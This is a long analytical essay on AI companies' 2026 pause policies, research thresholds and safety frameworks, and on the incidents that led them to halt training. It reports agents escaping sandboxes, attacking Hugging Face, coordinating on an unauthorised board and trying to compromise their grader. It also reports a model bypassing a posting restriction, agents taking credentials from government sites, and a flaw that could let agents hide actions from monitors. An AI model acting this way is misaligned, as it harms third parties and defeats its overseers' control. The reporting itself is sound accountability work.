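In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic made it explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though a company can do that without a policy. The policy now includes the words "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" for cases that the two conditions do not cover.

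That autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of his reasons was that he believes AI can be built safely, and he added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say there what evidence would change the company's mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei did not explain why he would discover that he was wrong, or why he would then stop, which are questions the first policy was supposed to answer.

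Anthropic is still willing to slow down. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company put off its next large training run by at least six weeks, a step Amodei called proactive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) says the October Roadmap includes a plan for a new policy on the pace of development. Anthropic may therefore adopt another written rule about speed less than a year after it removed the last one.

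### The research threshold keeps moving

Both delay conditions depend on the threshold for AI research, and Anthropic has rewritten that threshold's definition twice since February 2026.

Version 3.0 did not make clear whether compressing two years of AI progress into one meant doubling the progress itself or doubling each researcher's output, an easier threshold to reach. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant doubling progress.

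In July Anthropic said that either of two conditions would meet its threshold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

In Anthropic's example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain would have to be about 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

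The July text also covers a case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that the trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself.

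What happened next counts against any suspicion that the July change was a way to avoid declaring that the threshold had been met.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, follows the wording of Anthropic's filings for its share offering. An earlier filing warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier, the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.)

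Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The July definition allows for this by including progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. The consequences are less clear. The November declaration may well satisfy half of the first delay condition, which covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The other half requires clear evidence of a lead, and Anthropic decides whether that requirement is met.

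### What other developers wrote

In December 2025, METR counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the six companies with conditions for halting both release and development. Anthropic's stopping clause now depends on its competitors.

The other companies' clauses differ in what the company has to admit before it stops. OpenAI has to halt development only if it first declares that a model has reached its "Critical" level. xAI limits how many restricted questions its model may answer. That limit measures the model's refusals, so xAI can meet it without declaring how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed those refusals. This removes one reason to hide a capability, but it creates a reason to choose questions that the model will easily refuse.

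The broadest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The standard for stopping was that a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot bring its controls up to the required level.

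Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause, and often left it unclear who had the last word or could veto a decision. Magic made a much more definite promise. It said it would halt development if its models passed set benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready, so an outsider who knew the scores could tell whether it had kept the promise.

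Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. Anthropic was scored before the rewrite, when its policy still contained the pause pledge. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic got 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

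These scores measure written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their benchmark is also demanding, because it draws on aviation and nuclear power, which learned from decades of accidents. Still, vague wording matters particularly in a stopping clause, because if a company promised only to consider a pause, nobody can show later that it should have paused.

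They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explanation. When a company doesn't publish a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision weakened a commitment or improved it. Anthropic publishes a log, which is partly why its retreat drew much more criticism.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the text. They argue that it is better for a company that knows it will not pause to admit this than to leave the promise in place and break it later. They also valued the new reports, because no other leading developer gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, and because dangerous models can do harm inside a company before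 the public sees them.

They still worried that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken those policies without adding any transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability, without having to fall behind.

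People who had taken the pledge as binding were angrier. Over several years, one critic had asked Anthropic's staff about a vaguer promise he believed the company had made not to push AI capabilities forward. He says they disputed that promise but told him the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. He now argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if it can remove that condition at any time.

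An Anthropic employee who had defended the policy in 2023 replied that the text had stated the conditions for a pause very clearly, and that whether the company might later change them was a separate matter. The distinction is correct but does not help Anthropic much, because people wanted to know when the company would actually stop. That depended on whether its leaders would still accept the conditions once they were met.

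Karnofsky's defence is stronger where it concerns his own record. He had written publicly that if-then commitments were a route to regulation, and that early voluntary versions could include escape clauses. He also says he would never have agreed that only the details would change, because other large projects he has worked on changed almost beyond recognition. His published work gave fair warning to anyone who relied on it, but not to people who relied on the assurances the critic describes.

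Critics also object that the company treats the lack of political support for a pause as unchangeable. They wanted Amodei to tell the public that a coordinated pause was possible and desirable. Defenders reply that the new policy helps build outside auditing and regulation by showing what the whole industry would have to do. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would limit how fast AI may improve itself, but he continues to describe a pause as undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would favour a pause that bound every relevant developer.

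The argument was still going on in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, one of which was the abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei responded with a list of times Anthropic had made real sacrifices for safety, including strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these were real sacrifices. They are evidence that the company sometimes restrains itself, but a promise is most useful to outsiders when they cannot count on such restraint.

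### Have the assessments become franker?

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would write more honest assessments once a bad result no longer threatened to stop its work. The Risk Reports should show whether he was right. The policy sets a fairly high standard for them, since Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model seems to add little to the risk from rivals' models.

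Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about Anthropic, has found the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, valuable. He writes that they often reveal facts that embarrass the developers or alarm the public, which is some evidence of candour. But removing a hard stop cannot fully explain that candour, because OpenAI had not dropped its stopping clauses in the way Anthropic had. Anthropic was also disclosing awkward facts before it dropped its clauses, including its weak elicitation in 2024 and its doubts about Claude Opus 4.6.

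According to Mowshowitz, the outside evaluator METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement makes it less likely that Anthropic slanted the evidence to reach a convenient conclusion. But it is only a weak test of candour, because an honest company and an evasive one would both report a low risk if the risk was low. A stronger test would be a model that Anthropic privately considered dangerous and wanted to release anyway.

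Anthropic's rules still require a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers may publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information.

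Inside the company, however, the July version reduced access to the complete reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions, citing its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information. It would still be hard to keep 200 people quiet, but staff who see only the redacted version will find it harder to notice when a conclusion does not fit the evidence.

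Mowshowitz doubts that any specification for a risk report could keep a determined company from gaming it. He points out that Anthropic already keeps two documents, its scaling policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote to satisfy California's law. Calvin complains that the framework contains no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. If that is right, the scaling policy is the more informative document, and Anthropic can amend it as it likes.

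The November declaration is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's prediction. He had felt pressure not to declare that certain thresholds had been crossed, including the research threshold. Anthropic declared that one crossed nine months after it removed the stop. Under the old policy, the same finding could have forced the company to secure its models against state attackers or halt.

Other explanations are possible. Anthropic made the declaration in a share-offering document, where leaving out an important risk can bring lawsuits. Investors may also like to hear that a company's research is about to accelerate, which makes this danger easier to admit than most. And the company had more reason in November than in February to think it had crossed the line, because its models had improved. An admission that a model could help people build new biological weapons would be stronger evidence,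 because it would not appeal to investors.

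## When AI companies did stop work in 2026, what made them stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work in 2026, and each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Most of OpenAI's stops followed trouble with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. Only one stop began with a finding about a capability threshold.

Several of the stops affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The latest stop affected pretraining, the earlier and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

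| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Did a rule written beforehand require it? | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Only a general promise to slow or stop if the risk was unacceptable | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
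| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of new security controls | Until each piece of work met the controls | Partly, since its framework demands safeguards during development at the Critical level | Astra work that met the controls |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A procedure from August covered only the run that went wrong | Attacks by its own agents on its defences |
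| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | Possibly, if the company judged the risks too high for release | The halt covered release only |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | None known | Less risky training |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Apparently not | Smaller research |

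### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them. Roughly 95 per cent ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

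Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company detected it about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible.

OpenAI has described similar persistence in an internal model built for long tasks. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It also posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, because the benchmark's instructions called for it.

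OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the attack, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

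The company said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no total. Its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI later presented the two-week pause as putting "into action" its commitment to respond to an unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping development. OpenAI made that commitment in advance, but without specifying a test result that would trigger a stop, so the company has to decide what is unacceptable. In August OpenAI also conceded that it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework, which contains its safety thresholds.

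According to OpenAI, none of the models in the attack had reached the framework's Critical level, at which the company may have to halt development. A hard stop tied to that level would therefore not have been triggered in July. OpenAI may have set the threshold too high or underrated the research model. But the attack also happened because a sandbox failed, and a capability threshold does not measure how secure a sandbox is.

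### Why did OpenAI declare Astra Critical?

GPT-6 Astra had no part in the attack. The stop on Astra began on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

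A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI declared on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and it took full control of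 a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have been trying to avoid reaching its own threshold. If it had wanted to avoid the declaration, it could have skipped the second test or argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. It may have had more evidence than it published, but it interpreted the published evidence in a way that went against its immediate interest in releasing the model quickly.

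By the time the declaration came, however, it imposed little burden on OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, but it requires the company to halt development only until it has specified those safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had the safeguards in place and considered them good enough for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. The company released Astra soon afterwards and initially limited its advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

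OpenAI's decision on 7 August is therefore more revealing. It spoke up with only preliminary results, before its safeguards were ready, although it could have tested quietly for another month. In the weeks that followed, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But it also chose wording that gave it some flexibility. During the 25 days when OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, the duty attached to reaching that level did not clearly apply, and Astra work that met the new controls continued.

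The prospect of safeguards instead of a full stop probably made the announcement easier. In terms of the earlier model, D, the cost of declaring, was a delay of some weeks, which a large company can absorb. OpenAI had other reasons to be open, though:

- Outsiders can check cyber abilities fairly easily, because an attack on a piece of software either works or fails. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, and then to sell it, so someone would probably have exposed an understatement.
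- The Hugging Face attack had been public for less than three weeks. A company that played down its next model's hacking ability at that moment would have risked a much worse scandal.
- Customers who defend networks want a model that finds flaws, and OpenAI planned to offer them Astra's advanced features through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The Critical label was a warning, but it also advertised the product.

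These reasons would all apply less strongly to biological weapons, where tests are less conclusive and few honest customers want the dangerous ability, so OpenAI's openness about Astra is weak evidence of how it would handle a similar finding about biological weapons.

When a rule requires safeguards, some of the pressure on a company also shifts from how it rates the model to how it rates the safeguards. Karnofsky felt both pressures at Anthropic. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in its jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals. Other filters and monitors back up those refusals, and OpenAI had to judge whether the combination was sufficient. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, so no outsider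 had to agree before the release.

### The September pause

OpenAI's August procedures included a small hard stop. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams were supposed to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

A serious test of this arrangement came on 20 September, when an internal research model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the directory computers use to look up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause that followed to this escape. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the model kept running for another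 two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, as its wording suggests, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours because the shutdown mechanism failed, even though nobody had the discretion to refuse the stop.

OpenAI then stopped far more than its procedure required. It halted training and evaluation of most of its capable models, as Business Standard reports, and later said that this had hurt its competitive position. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that shortly before the pause, it emerged that agents collecting data on American government websites had gone beyond their tasks. They had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. Public attention may therefore have contributed to the decision.

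During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also barred its models from the internet. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October.

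These results reflect poorly on the earlier decision to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August after concluding that the new security requirements were in place, and within a month a model had found a way out. A supporter of the 2023 open letter had warned that a company that sets its own conditions feels competitive pressure to resume.

Outsiders had limited means of checking whether October's repairs were better. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production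 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Its framework forbids releasing a highly capable model until the risks are sufficiently low, so it may have required the halt, but the reported reason was the model's behaviour, not a new finding about its capabilities. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the previous Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, that model never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases. The decision to halt its successor suggests that OpenAI did not assume the improvement would last.

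### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also stopped some work during the summer. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it announced that its models had broken into three organisations. It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run came about differently. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and had therefore moved the run from November to January. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. But he had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies had to slow the pace at which they improve AI. According to Holland & Knight, one of his reasons was the Hugging Face incident, so an accident at a rival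 had influenced his thinking even if none at Anthropic caused the delay.

The scaling policy does not seem to have required the delay, even after the declaration of 10 November, because its first stopping condition also needs clear evidence of a significant lead. Amodei described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic seems unlikely to have had such evidence.

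UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the pause Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for part of the lost time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using its most advanced new models for research on their successors.

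In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside would expose such a deception. To settle the question, an outsider would need to see the original schedule and how Anthropic used its computers during those weeks. Anthropic also announced the delay on the last day of November, when the run should already have started.

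The announcement did not frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, less than two weeks after they began trading, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, including a cryptography result that Anthropic published the same day. But if shareholders do not mind a six-week delay, a company has little financial reason to hide a finding that would lead to one. They might react very differently to the multi-year halt that Karnofsky feared.

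### Late disclosure

Companies were sometimes slow to disclose what their models had done. On 18 September Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May, during a test of its cyber abilities. According to KTVU, the model had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed the breaches only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The Australian government learned only in September of a June breach of a Medicare portal.

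These were incidents, so they provide little direct evidence of how companies report capability findings. No pause rule is known to have caused either delay. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits or a failure to notice what had happened would each explain a company's silence without such a rule. Anthropic found its three cases by searching a very large number of old test runs. The Straits Times reports that by late October, after a review that began in July, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

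The delays are evidence against the idea that companies will be candid if nobody threatens to stop their work. They also show how much depends on outsiders being able to notice a problem. The victim of a break-in may find traces of it and complain, though it may still be unclear who was responsible. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce saw a resemblance to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently blame the company. If a developer underrates what an unreleased model can do, there is no victim to complain and there may be no trace outside the company.

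Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported unplanned or forbidden actions by models since July, none with significant consequences. A company may find it easier to admit to a break-in that did little damage.

### Discretion, rules and candour

Companies sometimes stop when they are free to continue, which is a point in favour of leaving the decision to them. OpenAI's September pause, for example, went well beyond any published requirement. But OpenAI's two broadest halts came after its agents had already reached places they should not have. Capability thresholds are supposed to trigger a response before a model has done anything wrong, and only the Astra controls of 7 August, which followed from a written rule, clearly worked that way. Anthropic's November delay was also precautionary, but it depended on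 the chief executive's decision that the existing standard was too low.

The cases do not show whether a stopping clause makes a company less honest, because the companies differed in too many other ways, including which abilities were in question and who was watching. OpenAI still had a stopping clause and declared Astra Critical. Anthropic had dropped its general pledge and also declared that a threshold had been crossed. Google was slow to disclose its breaches, but there is no sign that a stopping clause caused the delay.

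The stops were also too short to test Karnofsky's main worry. Those with a known length lasted from 11 days to a planned six weeks or so, and none forced a company to withdraw products it was already selling. In 2026, no company publicly reported a finding that would have halted its development for years. That could be because no model crossed such a threshold or because a company concealed that one had.

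These six cases are also not independent, because two companies account for all of them and the Hugging Face incident influenced several. The public record includes only the stops that companies chose to announce. If managers at a developer saw a worrying result in 2026, argued about it and decided to carry on, their decision would be the most useful evidence, but nobody outside the company would know to ask about it.

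## Can one company stop while its rivals carry on?

A company could test its models honestly, announce that one has crossed a threshold and stop the same day, yet the public might be no safer, because its competitors would still be working and some of them might be less careful. Anthropic cited this collective-action problem in its February 2026 policy as the reason for dropping its general promise to pause.

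### The case against stopping alone

Suppose three companies are within a few months of one another and the most careful one halts training. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week of delay lets the others release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. If the halt lasts long enough, the careful company falls behind the frontier and has less money for safety research and less influence on regulators. A company with weaker safeguards still builds the dangerous model, perhaps a little later.

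Karnofsky says slowing down might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure that the rest of the industry would do the same, but he does not find that plausible. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each gains by refusing to. He thinks some companies, which he declines to name, are not far behind the frontier and would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

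A table of invented payoffs shows what depends on this claim. It ranks four outcomes for each of three kinds of rival, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Worried rival | Rival in a prisoner's dilemma | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies pause | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the careful company pauses | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither pauses | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the rival pauses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the careful company stops, the worried rival stops too, because it prefers a shared pause (4) to continuing alone (3). The rival in a prisoner's dilemma keeps going, but it would sign an enforceable agreement, since it gets 3 if both pause and 2 if neither does. The opportunist also keeps going, but it would refuse the agreement because it prefers an open race to a shared pause.

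A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also treat one company's pause as an opportunity, so Karnofsky's remark is consistent with that model. His conclusion depends on the stronger claim that some competitors would rather race than have everyone stop. Pledges and voluntary agreements would not stop such competitors, and only a government could. If no competitors have that preference, a pause might work as the opening offer in a negotiation.

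At least one rival has sounded willing to accept a deal. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join. He answered "I think so", but added that coordination would be hard. However, it is easy to favour an agreement that nobody expects to happen. Shapira replays the interview in *Special Report* and says that a DeepMind policy lead later mocked the idea of a coordinated slowdown, so it is unclear whether Hassabis was speaking for the company.

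The objection also assumes that rivals keep up their pace when the leader stops. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this for Chinese developers. It puts them six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and adopt efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but, in ChinaTalk's view, would probably not eliminate it.

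These estimates are less reassuring for a company acting alone, because they assume that all the American developers slow down together, and neither scenario is a complete halt to training. A company's American rivals are usually only a few months behind, and probably depend much less on copying its models. In the passage that StanislavKrym posted, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The multi-year halt that Karnofsky feared under the old policy would last longer than either lead.

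### Escape clauses

The early policies tried to address this problem with escape clauses. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer could keep scaling if it believed other companies' scaling posed an unacceptably high risk. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

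Anthropic said in its first policy that it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. It would consult governments first. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any frontier developer, including an ordinary competitor, that had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the American government to regulate.

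OpenAI added a clause in 2025 that, as Rodriguez notes, allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce the change.

Both companies' clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Williams and Freund warned that a company therefore gains by understating its own share. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 10 in 1,000 on its own. If the same few criminals would use whichever model they could get, the two together might raise it by only 11 in 1,000. Each company can then truthfully say that its model adds 1 in 1,000, so both carry on and neither takes responsibility for the other 10.

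If the two models attracted different criminals, the total would be nearly 20 and each model would add nearly 10. A company that wants to use the clause will argue that those groups overlap heavily, and outsiders have little data to contradict it. The company also gains by exaggerating the danger of its rival's model, which it usually knows much less about than its own.

METR's wording works against this temptation by requiring a company to declare the danger publicly before it may continue. But the company must also call the danger immediate, which a company in the grey zone cannot honestly do. Karnofsky says it would not obviously have been wrong to keep Anthropic's old policy until the company had to invoke its clause. But he feared that nobody would react, and that other developers would learn they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

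### Should a careful company stop first?

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries that fear AI are morally obliged to unilaterally stop building it. He objects to stopping "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", according to his definition as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

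Alexander supports a worldwide pause. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he made fun of opponents who answer every proposal for a mutual pause as if it were unilateral. He disagrees with SURA's advocates about what to do if no worldwide pause comes. *Contra Scott on SURA*, by Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises Alexander's fallback. Safety-minded companies would build as long a lead as possible and pause together just before AI became dangerously superhuman. They would use that lead, which a company that had already stopped would not have, to make one system safe, then release it at the last moment before less careful developers caught up.

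Alexander's strongest point is that a worldwide pause will probably not happen, so much of the hope for a good outcome rests on the fallback. Mowshowitz accepts this, though he rejects much of the essay. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander compares one company stopping alone to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He says that people who try and fail to strike a bargain shouldn't then press the better side to surrender.

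Buterin objects that every developer can believe it is the good one, so the fallback is in practice an ordinary race for dominance. Pace thinks the disarmament analogy leaves out the weapon's danger to everyone, including its owner. He imagines a world where firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and asks whether anyone should reward a country for building a stockpile to get ahead of a worse country.

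The two sides also disagree about how much a short lead is worth. Alexander gave a very well-executed version of his fallback a more than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution to alignment within a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, a careful company gives up little by stopping, because its lead would be too short to solve alignment.

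Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), arguing that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, one leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It resumes training if other developers do not pause too.

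Irving's strongest point is about promising to pause if rivals do, which looks like a smaller sacrifice than stopping alone. To keep that promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies seldom do. A company that has already stopped has made its own position much clearer.

The earlier payoffs show why the option to resume matters. Suppose the race lasts four periods, and the rival in a prisoner's dilemma collects its payoff in each. If the careful company stops for good, the rival gets 16 by continuing and 12 by stopping too, so it continues. If the careful company will resume after one period unless the rival joins, the rival gets only 4 + 2 + 2 + 2, or 10, by continuing, so it does better by stopping too. An opportunist would still continue, since that gives it 13 and stopping gives it 8.

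The careful company can also justify a short pause when its rival is less likely to join. Suppose its payoff in each period is 3 when both companies pause, 2 when neither does, and 1 when it pauses alone.

| Careful company's choice | Total if the rival follows | Total if the rival goes on | Chance of following at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | – | 8 | – |
| Pause, and resume after one period if nobody follows | 12 | 7 | 20% |
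| Pause for all four periods regardless | 12 | 4 | 50% |

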